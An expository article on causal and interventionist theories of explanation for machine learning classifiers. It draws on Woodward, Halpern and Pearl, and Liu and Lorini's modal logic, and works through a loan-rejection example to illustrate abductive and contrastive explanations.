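# Causal and interventionist accounts of explanation for machine learning classifiers

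## Classifiers, causal models and interventions

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a bank's classifier might label a loan application "accept" or "reject", and a hospital's might label a brain scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Many classifiers are neural networks whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers seldom reveals why an applicant got a particular answer. Explainable AI is the research field that looks for such reasons. In causal and interventionist accounts, one family of proposals in this field, an explanation of a decision is a claim about whether the decision would change if somebody intervened to set certain parts of the description to new values.

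The accounts have separate origins. The philosopher James Woodward based a general theory of explanation on what would happen to an outcome if one manipulated the factors that explain it. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) adopts his notion of invariance, the property of staying the same under a stated set of interventions, and constructs a modal logic (a logic of necessity and possibility) for classifiers. Another line of work starts from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who defined causes using systems of equations. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies a later version of those definitions to networks that label pictures.

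### A loan application

A feature is one item in the description of a case. In a loan application, the features might include income and employment status; in a picture, they are the colour and intensity of each pixel. An instance is an assignment of values to all the features, so it represents one possible applicant or picture. The classifier gives every instance a label.

In an example from Liu and Lorini, a bank's classifier takes four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant is male, is employed, owns property and lives in the city centre. It accepts exactly those applicants who are employed and are also male or property owners, which covers six of the 2⁴ = 16 possible instances. Living in the city centre has no effect on the decision. A man needs only a job to be accepted, while a woman must also own property. Alice is employed and rents a flat in the centre, but she is rejected because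 she is neither male nor a property owner.

If Alice asks why she was rejected, stating the rule would give her a true answer, but the same one would apply to the other nine instances that the rule rejects. She presumably wants to know what about her own application led to this result. Liu and Lorini distinguish two questions she might be asking. An answer to "why was I rejected?" identifies features of hers that keep the decision in place whatever values the other features take. An answer to "why was I not accepted?" identifies features whose change would have led to acceptance. Both answers depend on what the classifier returns for applicants who differ from her in some respect, and who may not exist. A theory of explanation therefore needs a precise way to describe changed inputs, and causal models provide one.

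### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine their values. Chockler and Halpern divide the variables into exogenous ones, which represent background conditions and get their values from factors outside the model, and endogenous ones, which each have their own equation. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. Chockler and Halpern consider only models whose equations contain no loops, so a context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

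*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with a forest fire. The endogenous variables are FF (the forest burns), L (lightning strikes) and MD (an arsonist drops a match), each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The equation MD = U₂ makes the match depend on an exogenous variable U₂, which might stand for the arsonist's state of mind. If lightning and a match are each enough to start a fire, FF = 1 whenever L = 1 or MD = 1.

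An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual equation no longer applies. To represent the arsonist not dropping the match, one replaces MD = U₂ with MD = 0, leaves the other equations unchanged, and recalculates the values in the same context. FF is still 1 if lightning struck, but is now 0 if it didn't. Some papers call the same operation perturbation or manipulation.

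The equations run in one direction. Chockler and Halpern give the example X = U + Y, which makes X equal to 5 when U is 2 and Y is 3 but does not make Y equal to X − U. Because of this asymmetry, intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Observing that the forest burned is evidence that lightning struck or a match fell, but setting FF to 1 by taking a flamethrower to the trees does not change L or MD, because FF does not occur in their equations.

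In the standard notation, M is the model and u is the context. The formula (M, u) ⊨ [MD ← 0](FF = 0) means that in this context, the forest does not burn after an intervention sets MD to 0. The intervention is written in square brackets, followed by the result in round brackets.

### Any classifier as a two-layer model

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give a recipe that turns any classification problem into a causal model. The features become endogenous variables, the classifier's output becomes one more, and an instance corresponds to the context that gives the features their values. For the bank's rule, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are:

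- male = U₁
- employed = U₂
- owner = U₃
- centre = U₄
- decision = 1 if employed = 1 and at least one of male and owner is 1; otherwise decision = 0

Alice is represented by the context (0, 1, 0, 1), for which the last equation gives decision = 0. To find what the decision would have been if her form had listed a property, we replace the third equation with owner = 1 and recompute. The decision becomes 1, or in the notation above, (M, u) ⊨ [owner ← 1](decision = 1).

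This is a two-layer model, which some papers call "depth-2". The features determine the output, and no feature appears in another feature's equation. The features are therefore causally independent, which Chockler and Halpern define to mean that setting some of them does not change the others in any context. Because this definition concerns interventions, the features can still be strongly associated statistically. For example, the bank's real applicants with jobs may own property far more often than those without, and the model can represent this if U₂ and U₃ tend to take the value 1 together.

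The two-layer model leaves out the many internal layers between a neural network's input and output. Its last equation specifies only which output goes with which input, so the approach can be used on systems whose internals nobody can inspect. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that the input/output relation is all that is needed, so the classifier can be treated as a black box. Philosophers have long argued over how to tell causation from correlation, and over whether an explanation must trace a chain of intermediate causes. In Liu and Lorini's view, these disputes don't arise for a system with only inputs and one output, because they require a more complex causal structure.

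### The but-for test, necessity and sufficiency

Under the but-for test, a feature's value is a cause of the decision if the decision would have been different without that value. To apply the test to Alice, we change one entry in her application at a time and leave the other three as they are.

| Change to Alice's application | male, employed, owner, centre | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 0, 1 | reject |
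| male ← 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | accept |
| employed ← 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | reject |
| owner ← 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | accept |
| centre ← 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | reject |

Not being male and owning no property both pass the test. Each was necessary for the rejection, in the sense that changing it alone would have prevented the rejection. Alice's job and address both fail. An applicant's address never affects the decision, and Alice's job counts in her favour, so taking it away could only have hurt her.

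A set of feature values is sufficient for a decision if fixing those values guarantees the decision whatever the remaining features are. When male = 0 and owner = 0, the rule rejects all four combinations of employed and centre, so these two values are together sufficient for rejection. Neither is sufficient alone, since a woman with a job and a property gets a loan, and so does a man with a job and no property. Logicians call a smallest sufficient set an abductive explanation. They call a smallest set of features whose change alters the decision, with the others held fixed, a contrastive explanation. Alice's rejection has one abductive explanation, her sex and lack of property together, and two contrastive explanations, her sex and her lack of property separately.

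The difference between necessity and sufficiency is greater for a second applicant, Beth, who matches Alice except that she has no job. Giving her a job leaves her a woman without property, whom the rule rejects. Changing only her sex, or only her ownership, leaves her unemployed, and the rule rejects her again. No single value of Beth's passes the but-for test, yet it would be absurd to conclude that her rejection had no cause. She has two separate sufficient sets, unemployment by itself and the pair that Alice also has, so removing one still leaves the other. Acceptance requires changing her employment together with either her sex or her ownership. Cases like Beth's are one reason for defining causes as sets of values. Halpern and Pearl's notion of an actual cause does so, and it also permits holding other variables at their actual values during the test.

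### The output and the fact it predicts

In the two-layer model, setting male to 1 changes an entry on Alice's form, but not Alice herself. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this distinction explicit with two variables for every feature, one for the object's true property and one for the value entered into the algorithm. Normally the second has the same value as the first. An intervention on the input breaks this link, so we can study the input's effect without knowing how the true properties influence one another. The output is likewise a value the system computes, not a property of the outside world.

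The distinction matters because most classifiers predict something, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient has a tumour, and what causes the label need not cause the default or the tumour. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a classifier that screens hospital visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. Symptoms are good evidence of infection because they are effects of it, so taking cough drops may change the prediction without changing the infection. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses hiring as its running example. A master's degree in software engineering and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can both raise an applicant's chance of an interview. The degree makes the applicant better qualified, while GitHub activity is only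 a sign of being qualified and can be generated automatically. In a more extreme case, repainting a few pixels of a scan may change the label from "tumour" to "no tumour" without making the patient any healthier.

The kind of cause an explanation should cite depends on what the person wants it for. The 2022 paper distinguishes contesting a decision from acting to reverse it. If Alice wants to contest the decision, she needs to know the causes of the output, and her best argument is that her sex is among them. If she wants advice on becoming a safer borrower, a list of those causes may mislead her.

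### Where the accounts divide

The tests above considered all sixteen instances, but excluding some of them can change the explanation. Suppose the bank offers this loan only to people buying a first home, so that no applicant owns property. Then being a woman is sufficient for rejection by itself, and the explanation no longer needs to mention ownership. Liu and Lorini allow for such restrictions by letting a model omit instances that cannot occur; their example is a pregnant male. Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a set of contexts, which the person asking can narrow. An account of explanation therefore needs to specify which interventions count, and allowing fewer of them generally makes it easier for a short list of features to be sufficient.

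An interventionist account also has to specify what must stay the same under interventions. As Liu and Lorini read Woodward, the generalisation that connects causes to effects should be invariant, whereas researchers on explainable AI usually ask for the decision to be invariant. The bank's rule holds for all sixteen instances, however one alters the application, but Alice's rejection holds only as long as her sex and ownership status do not change. When a network returns a number, "the decision" could mean either the score or the label. If a network puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.66 and the threshold for "high risk" is 0.5, a change to the input that lowers the score to 0.55 preserves the label but not the score.

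The sharpest disagreement is over whether to change features separately. Suppose that Alice would own a property if she lived anywhere but the expensive centre, so that the equation for ownership is owner = 1 − centre. The bank's rule is unchanged and still doesn't use her address. But setting centre to 0 now makes owner 1, which changes the decision to acceptance. Her address therefore passes the but-for test in this model, although it fails in the two-layer one. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes the two cases by calling the thing in the world a "variable" and the model's input a "feature", since a variable may affect a prediction through other variables even when its own feature does not. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) illustrates the same contrast with two loan diagrams, one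 in which the features are inputs that can be changed independently and one in which a causal model links them.

Kelly and Chockler report that all black-box explanation tools work on the assumption that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a program's inputs can be set one at a time, whatever dependencies exist outside the computer. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, thinks the assumption rarely holds for explanations that guide action, because changing one thing in the world tends to change others. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, agree with Beckers and include the dependencies in the model. In their example of a bank that predicts default, high expenses without a high income can produce negative cashflow, so changing an applicant's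 expenses may also change the cashflow entry before the network computes the risk.

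## Woodward's account of explanation applied to classifiers

The questions of which interventions count and what must stay the same under them come from an older debate in the philosophy of science about what makes something an explanation. Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) report in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* that the dominant idea in this debate in the second half of the twentieth century was that every successful explanation must appeal to laws. The best-known version is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means relating to laws).

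### From laws to invariant generalisations

For Hempel, an explanation is an argument. Its conclusion describes the phenomenon to be explained, and its premises must include at least one law of nature, as *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* sets out. Hempel's original 1948 account concentrated on deductive arguments about particular events. For example, an engineer could explain why a rail expanded by citing the day's heat and the law that steel expands when heated.

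The bank's rule and the four entries on Alice's form entail her rejection, so they satisfy the deductive part of the model. But the model also requires a law. Woodward lists the criteria that philosophers have usually proposed for laws, including that a law has no exceptions and refers to no particular object or place. The bank's rule refers to one bank, which could change it at any time. If explanations need laws in this sense, the rule cannot explain Alice's rejection.

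One can also deduce a cause from its effect, but the effect doesn't explain the cause. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, repeats a standard example. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Only the first calculation explains its result, because the flagpole causes the shadow and not the reverse. But Buijsman adds that if an algorithm takes the shadow's length as input and returns the height, the shadow's length does explain the output.

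Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, keep the form of an argument but replace the law:

- X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
- Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
- therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the actual values of the factors cited, y is the outcome, and g is the generalisation that connects them. The values must be at least approximately true of the case, and g must be invariant under "testing interventions". A testing intervention gives the factors new values for which g yields an outcome other than y. g is invariant under it if that outcome would really have occurred. Setting owner to 1 on Alice's form is a testing intervention, since the rule then yields acceptance, but setting centre to 0 is not, since the rule still yields rejection.

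A generalisation can pass this test without resembling a law. In Hitchcock and Woodward's example, the height of a plant is Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser and U unknown sources of error. The formula may not hold for other plants, but it is still explanatory if changing the water by ΔX₁ and the fertiliser by ΔX₂ would have changed this plant's height by roughly a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, Woodward likewise holds that explanatory generalisations in biology must be invariant but need not meet most of the other standard criteria for laws.

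### Interventions and degrees of invariance

Woodward places four conditions on an intervention that changes X to find out its effect on Y:

- The intervention causes X to take its new value.
- It overrides the other causes of X, so that X depends on the intervention alone.
- Any effect it has on Y goes through X.
- It is statistically independent of other causes of Y that act by a route avoiding X.

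Suppose a gardener waters the plant with a high-pressure hose and damages it. The plant's height then reflects the damage as well as the water, so changing X₁ this way doesn't count as an intervention on X₁. Researchers design controlled experiments to approximate the ideal that the four conditions describe.

Liu and Lorini quote Woodward's remark that invariance is "a *modal* notion". A modal claim concerns what would, could or must happen, rather than what did happen. For example, two formulas might fit every plant grown so far equally well, but one might stop holding as soon as somebody changed the watering.

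Invariance also comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that a generalisation must pass a threshold of invariance to explain anything, and that beyond it, more invariance makes for a deeper explanation. They describe seven ways one generalisation can improve on another. It may be more accurate over the same range, or hold over a wider one, as special relativity holds at speeds where Newton's laws fail. Perhaps the most fundamental improvement, in their view, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law calculates how long an object takes to fall from the height of the drop, but it gives the wrong answer on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they hold on Mars too, and they show that the time depends on those quantities.

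These virtues can conflict, since a rough formula for plant height may predict better in its own domain than a physiological theory that explains more. Hitchcock and Woodward also require stability near the actual values, because one can contrive a version of Galileo's law that is correct for the actual height and a few others but wrong everywhere in between. A similar problem arises for pictures, because their pixels can change by tiny amounts and a rule might be right about a few scattered images but wrong about all their neighbours. The requirement has no obvious counterpart for the bank's form, because yes-or-no features have no values in between.

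### Generalisations about a black box

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a man with a rare disease, and the company that licenses the software will only say that it is very accurate. Its accuracy may be a reason to believe the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why the classifier made it. His doctor could enter a copy of his record with only the heart rate lowered. If the diagnosis disappears, heart rate made a difference to the output, and the doctor has the beginnings of an explanation in Woodward's sense.

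Woodward's definition of explanation requires a generalisation that is approximately true, yields the actual outcome for the actual values, and correctly gives a different outcome for at least one intervention. Buijsman adapts this definition to a black box b that returned b(X₁) for the input X₁. An explanation is then a generalisation G such that G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, where ε is a margin of error that we choose. There must also be another input X₂ for which G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε and b(X₂) differs from b(X₁).

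Buijsman offers this as a first version, and it needs a small change when the output is a score. If b(X₁) is 0.66, b(X₂) is 0.65 and ε is 0.02, a generalisation that returns 0.655 for every input satisfies both conditions but explains nothing. Requiring the two outputs to differ by more than 2ε rules out such generalisations, because no constant can be within ε of both.

This definition includes a generalisation, unlike the more popular proposal of Wachter and colleagues (2018), who explain an output by stating a change to the input that would have altered it. Buijsman thinks that such counterfactuals explain only when they suggest a rule. "If the baseball had been slower, the window would not have broken" is helpful because we infer that glass breaks above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" may be just as true, since a heavy enough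 Earth would pull the ball to the ground first, but we learn very little from it unless we can supply the physics. With classifiers, we often can't supply the rule. One image classifier labels a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labels it correctly when the shovel is red or blue. The counterfactual about the shovel's colour is true and close to the original, but we still don't know what the classifier does with yellow things in general.

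Buijsman also appeals to experiments with users, but the evidence is less favourable than he suggests. A 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues tested a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two counterfactual cases per decision did no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor behind the advice, but no better at predicting what the system would do, which is the closer test of whether somebody can answer what-if questions. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. Earlier studies by Lim and colleagues, however, found that decision rules led to the most accurate predictions.

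Buijsman considers a rule deeper when its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader and its accuracy is greater. He lets the scope extend beyond a single model. This seems to conflict with Hitchcock and Woodward, who hold that the generality that matters is across possible states of the same object, not across different objects. One way to reconcile the two views is to treat the training data as a variable, much as Newton's laws treat a planet's mass. A rule about which training sets produce classifiers that call yellow things bananas would then replace the rule "This classifier calls yellow things bananas".

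Woodward's account doesn't attribute motives to the classifier. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that, on one common view, explaining a decision by reasons means showing it in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective, which assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models are not decision-makers of this kind, and the paper concludes that causal explanations are a better way to understand what explainable AI tools produce.

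### Whether the closest counterfactual finds the causes

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, is less critical of bare counterfactuals. He adopts Woodward's definition of a cause but leaves the generalisation aside. He asks whether the counterfactual method finds the causes of an output, and whether it finds all of them, but he doesn't propose to replace it.

He uses a definition on which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. In his example, a bank rejects Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000 and has savings of 20,000. The explanation for her rejection lists three changes that would each have reversed the decision: 4,000 more income, 4,000 more savings, or being six years younger. Each changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, so each correctly identifies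 a cause.

The method can still leave causes out, because it looks for the smallest changes that reverse the decision. If a small change to income is enough, the search may never report that an extreme change to debt would also have reversed it. Baron's second applicant, Alex, suspects that the bank rejected him because of his race. A dishonest bank could define "smallest" so that any change to race counts as larger than any change to income, savings or debt. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even where changing it alone would have reversed the decision. An honest bank could also omit race by excluding changes that applicants can't make. Such omissions are a serious problem for applicants deciding whether to contest a decision.

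Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one with all the causes of the output and one with practical changes they might make. To compile the list of causes, he tests groups of features as well as single features, because changing race and income together might reverse a decision that neither change reverses alone. Beth's rejection, for example, would not be reversed by any single change. He calls each feature in such a group a part of a cause.

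As Baron words it, however, this test can count features that the classifier ignores. It makes a feature part of a cause if the feature is not a cause alone but is one in conjunction with others. Alice's address is not a cause of her rejection, and the rule never uses it. But changing her sex and her address together reverses the decision, so her address qualifies as part of a cause. Alex's race could likewise appear on the list even if the model ignored it. A search for the closest counterfactual avoids this problem because undoing an unnecessary change always brings the input closer to the original, but Baron's full list does not require closeness. The list should include only groups of features that reverse the decision when changed together but would not if any feature were left out. For Alice, that leaves her sex and her lack of property, each alone, which are also her two contrastive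 explanations.

Another difficulty is what "stay fixed" means. Woodward's definition, as Baron gives it, holds the other variables fixed "at some value", which Baron takes to mean their actual values. With Beth's sex at its actual value and no property, giving her a job changes nothing, but with her sex set to male, a job gets her the loan. Woodward's wording therefore suits the question of whether employment can ever affect the bank's decisions, while Baron's reading suits the question of what caused this particular decision.

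Computing the full list may also require a lot of computation. Four features form 15 non-empty groups and twenty form more than a million, and each group has many combinations of values to try. Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible.

### What stays invariant

Liu and Lorini don't treat the shift from an invariant generalisation to an invariant decision as a difficulty. But the two requirements can look like opposites, because a testing intervention is one under which the outcome should change, while an abductive explanation concerns interventions under which the outcome stays the same.

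Hitchcock and Woodward give a reason to distrust the second kind of stability. Any true generalisation still holds under many changes in background conditions, such as the price of tea in China, and in their view this alone doesn't make it even minimally explanatory. Alice's abductive explanation, that she is not male and owns no property, guarantees that she would still be rejected if her job and address changed, but these are background conditions in the same sense.

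Every feature in an abductive explanation matters to the decision because the explanation must be a smallest sufficient set. If we drop one feature, the rest no longer guarantee the decision, so some instance shares the remaining features but gets a different decision. That instance must differ from the original in the dropped feature, since the full set guarantees the original decision. So for every feature in the set, there is an intervention that changes it, perhaps along with features outside the set, and changes the decision. For example, Beth's unemployment is a smallest sufficient set by itself, and the intervention that makes her an employed man changes the decision. A set that is merely sufficient may include features for which no such intervention exists.

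This argument assumes that the features concerned can take every combination of values. If they can, the abductive explanation does imply that testing interventions exist, but it doesn't specify them or give a formula for the outcome under each.

If the generalisation is the classifier's input-output function, it correctly gives the classifier's output for every possible input, so it is invariant under every intervention on the features and its invariance has no degrees. Invariance does come in degrees when we replace the function with a simpler rule, as Buijsman does, and ask how far the rule can be trusted. It also comes in degrees when we keep the function and ask which changes leave a particular decision the same. The word "invariance" therefore covers two different properties, and a theorem about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

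### The objection from mathematics

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman has since questioned whether any of these explanations are causal. He argues that a trained model is an abstract object, because training fits a function to pairs of inputs and outputs, and that a function, like a number, doesn't cause anything. He draws a further argument from philosophers who regard software as a specification that many machines can carry out. On this view, a bug or a faulty chip can make a particular run go wrong without changing what the program was supposed to compute.

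The obvious reply is that people receive decisions from a running system, not an abstract function. Erasmus and colleagues (2021), whom Buijsman quotes, describe a network that analyzes mammograms. Entering an image starts a causal process in which signals pass from node to node until the output appears, and somebody can intervene on that process by entering a different image. Buijsman accepts that this process takes place but thinks the people asking for explanations want to understand the function, not the electronics.

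The disagreement matters less in practice than one might expect. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions and finds that changes to a model's input can meet them. We can set the input directly, whatever it depended on before, and we know that it affects the output only through the function. Counterfactuals are also easier to make sense of here than in most of mathematics. To work out what would have happened if the income entry had been higher, we only need to evaluate the same function at another input, whereas "if 2 + 2 were 5" describes something impossible, and philosophers have proposed impossible worlds to make sense of such sentences.

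The direction of explanation is harder to recover, because equations have none. Tools that search for the nearest input with a desired output even seem to give counterfactuals that run backwards, from output to input. Buijsman locates the asymmetry in the order of execution. A program computes its later values from its earlier ones, so changing the input can change the output, but overwriting the output during a run doesn't change the input. He allows that this asymmetry may rest on causation in the machines that run the program. If so, the causal account retains its most important part, which is that inputs explain outputs and not the reverse.

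The objection is stronger for explanations that don't concern a particular run. Suppose a disease is more common in women than in men, and somebody asks why a test for carriers can't be fair to both sexes in every respect. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved that, except in very special cases, any such test must have at least one of three faults: its risk estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. No change to a patient's record explains this, and there is no order of execution to appeal to. Saatsi and Pexton (2013) found a similar difficulty for Woodward's account outside computing. They argue that its counterfactual part covers some non-causal explanations of regularities, and that we should stop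 treating causation as part of what makes these explanations work.

### What the listener already knows

A classifier's decision usually depends on several features, whether causally or mathematically, and the theory described so far doesn't determine which of them an explanation should mention. Philosophers have often treated that choice as a matter of presentation, but Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) build their theory around it in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They keep the interventionist idea that "because" expresses a dependence relation, typically a causal one, and add a model of a speaker and a listener.

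The listener begins with a set of possible causal situations, each with a probability. On hearing "because X", he discards those in which X is not a cause. A cooperative speaker anticipates this and chooses the cause that maximizes how well he will act, minus any penalty for saying it. A more sophisticated listener also draws conclusions from her choice. The goodness of an explanation is how much hearing it increases the listener's expected reward.

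In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour with a thatched roof asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, it takes both, or either is enough. In fact it takes both, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each eliminates one of the four possibilities. Only the first explanation bears on whether he should replace his roof. Replacing it is worth 0 in every case. Keeping it is worth 1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 otherwise.

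The size of the benefit depends on how reliably the neighbour chooses. He already leans towards replacing the roof, since keeping it has an expected value of −½. An explanation that cites thatch lowers this to −1, and one that cites drought raises it to −⅓. A neighbour who always picks the better option replaces his roof with either explanation or none, so neither helps him. A neighbour whose choices are noisier can be affected by both. With the model's rationality parameter at 1, and a listener who takes statements literally, he replaces the roof with a probability of 62% before any explanation, 73% after hearing about the thatch and 58% after hearing about the drought. The drought explanation therefore makes him slightly more likely to choose badly, even though it is true.

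When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants, Harding and colleagues assume a general interest in control, which they call a manipulation game. The listener names one variable, and his score is the probability, across all contexts, that changing it would change the outcome. If all sixteen instances of the bank's form are equally likely, employment scores ¾, sex and ownership score ¼ each, and address scores 0. Employment is therefore the most useful variable to know about for influencing the bank's decisions in general, but it would be a poor answer for Alice, who already has a job.

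What a speaker leaves out can also be informative. In another of the paper's examples, a man arrives late and finds his friend angry with him. He asks a third person why, wondering whether the friend is also angry about a forgotten birthday. The answer "Because you were late" tells him nothing new about his lateness, but he can infer that the birthday was not a cause, since otherwise the third person would have mentioned it. If the bank tells Alice only that she owns no property, she may conclude that her sex played no part. This inference is reasonable only if the speaker is well informed and cooperative, as Harding and colleagues assume, and a bank that expects a discrimination claim has a motive not to be cooperative.

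## A modal logic of decisions that stay the same

Before a bank can choose which reason to give Alice, someone must work out which reasons are true of its classifier. Liu and Lorini designed binary-input classifier logic (BCL) to express and check claims about such reasons. "Binary-input" means that every feature is a yes-or-no question, as on the bank's form, but there can be more than two possible decisions. BCL has an operator for what stays true however certain features change, which Liu and Lorini use to define abductive explanation, contrastive explanation, counterfactuals and bias.

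### Instances, decisions and fixed features

A classifier model is a pair C = (S, f), where S is a set of instances and f is a function that gives each instance one decision from a finite list. Liu and Lorini write an instance as the set of features whose answer is "yes", so Alice is s = {employed, centre}. In the bank's model, S contains all sixteen instances, and the decisions are 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

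The simplest formulas are atoms. The atom owner is true at an instance if its "owner" entry is yes, and its negation ¬owner is true if the entry is no. Decisions have atoms of their own: t(c) is true at s if f(s) = c. At Alice's instance, employed, centre, ¬male, ¬owner and t(0) are all true. The usual connectives combine atoms into longer formulas, such as the bank's rule, which is true at all sixteen instances:

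t(1) ↔ (employed ∧ (male ∨ owner))

Each of these formulas describes one instance at a time. To describe changes, BCL adds an operator [X] for every finite set X of features. The formula [X]φ means "φ holds whatever the features outside X are". It is true at s if φ is true at every instance in S that agrees with s on the features in X:

(C, s) ⊨ [X]φ if and only if (C, s′) ⊨ φ for every s′ ∈ S such that s ∩ X = s′ ∩ X

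The brackets list the features that stay fixed. This is the reverse of the notation for causal models, where the brackets in [owner ← 1] contain the variable that changes. The companion formula ⟨X⟩φ is short for ¬[X]¬φ and means that φ is true at one or more of the instances that agree with s on X. Three examples at Alice's instance show how the operators work:

- [{male, owner}]t(0) is true. Four instances share her sex and lack of property, and the rule rejects all four.
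- [{male}]t(0) is false. Eight instances share her sex, and the rule accepts two of them, the employed women who own property.
- ⟨{employed, owner, centre}⟩t(1) is true. Only two instances share these three features with her, her own and that of a man who is otherwise identical, and the rule accepts the man.

The last example is a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") test because it fixes every feature except one. Liu and Lorini call the general reading of [X] *selectis paribus*, "selected things being equal". [∅] fixes nothing, so [∅]φ means that φ is true throughout S. The other operators can be rewritten using [∅]. For example, at Alice's instance, [{male, owner}]t(0) is equivalent to [∅]((¬male ∧ ¬owner) → t(0)).

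All these operators range over S only. In the first-home version of the loan, where no applicant owns property, S shrinks to eight instances and [{male}]t(0) becomes true of Alice.

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, apply the same language to legal precedent. Each feature is a factor that favours one side, and the outcome is 1 if the plaintiff must win, 0 if the defendant must win and ? if past cases permit either, so ¬t(1) doesn't imply t(0). In one example, a plaintiff won a trade secret dispute. The defendant had obtained the secret by deceit and the plaintiff had taken security measures, but the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The formula ⟨∅⟩(d ∧ t(1)), where d lists the factors present and absent, requires the classifier to decide this case the same way. A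 further formula ensures that strengthening the winner's side never changes the outcome, so a later plaintiff whose case differs only in that they disclosed nothing must also win. Liu, Lorini and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some model of this kind makes all its formulas true.

### Abductive explanations

A literal is a feature atom or its negation, and a term is a conjunction of literals, usually written λ. Atm(λ) is the set of features that appear in λ. If every instance at which λ is true gets decision c, then λ is an implicant of c. It is a prime implicant if it would no longer guarantee c without any one of its literals. In BCL:

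PImp(λ, c) = [∅](λ → (t(c) ∧ ⋀ₚ ⟨Atm(λ) \ {p}⟩¬t(c)))

The symbol ⋀ₚ joins one formula for each feature p in λ, and Atm(λ) \ {p} is the set of features in λ other than p. Testing the literals one at a time is enough, because a term that fails to guarantee c still fails after losing more literals.

The bank's rule has four prime implicants. For acceptance they are employed ∧ male and employed ∧ owner, and for rejection they are ¬employed and ¬male ∧ ¬owner. They describe the classifier as a whole, without reference to any applicant. An abductive explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the case in question:

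AXp(λ, c) = λ ∧ PImp(λ, c)

Alice satisfies only one of the two prime implicants for rejection, ¬male ∧ ¬owner, while Beth, who has no job, satisfies both.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call these terms "sufficient reasons" and use them to define "because". A decision is made "because λ" only if λ is its sole sufficient reason. The bank therefore rejected Alice because she is neither male nor an owner, but no statement of this form is true of Beth. The paper also defines "even if". Beth would be rejected even if she had a job, because she is neither male nor an owner. To test this statement, we change Beth's employment entry, which gives Alice's instance, and check whether the stated term is the sole sufficient reason for the decision on that instance.

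Liu and Lorini make the connection with invariance in their Proposition 5, which shows that the following equivalence holds at every instance of every model:

AXp(λ, c) ↔ λ ∧ [Atm(λ)]t(c) ∧ ⋀ₚ ⟨Atm(λ) \ {p}⟩¬t(c)

The formula [Atm(λ)]t(c) no longer contains the global operator [∅]. If λ is true of the actual case, then λ is true at exactly those instances that agree with the case on λ's features, so it is enough to consider changes to this case that keep those features fixed. The formula expresses invariance under intervention, meaning that the decision remains c whatever values we give the other features.

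For Alice, [Atm(λ)]t(c) is the formula [{male, owner}]t(0) checked above. The rest of the equivalence requires that neither literal in λ can be dropped. If we fix only her lack of property, an employed man without property gets a different decision, so ⟨{owner}⟩¬t(0) is true. If we fix only her sex, an employed woman with property also gets a different decision, so ⟨{male}⟩¬t(0) is true.

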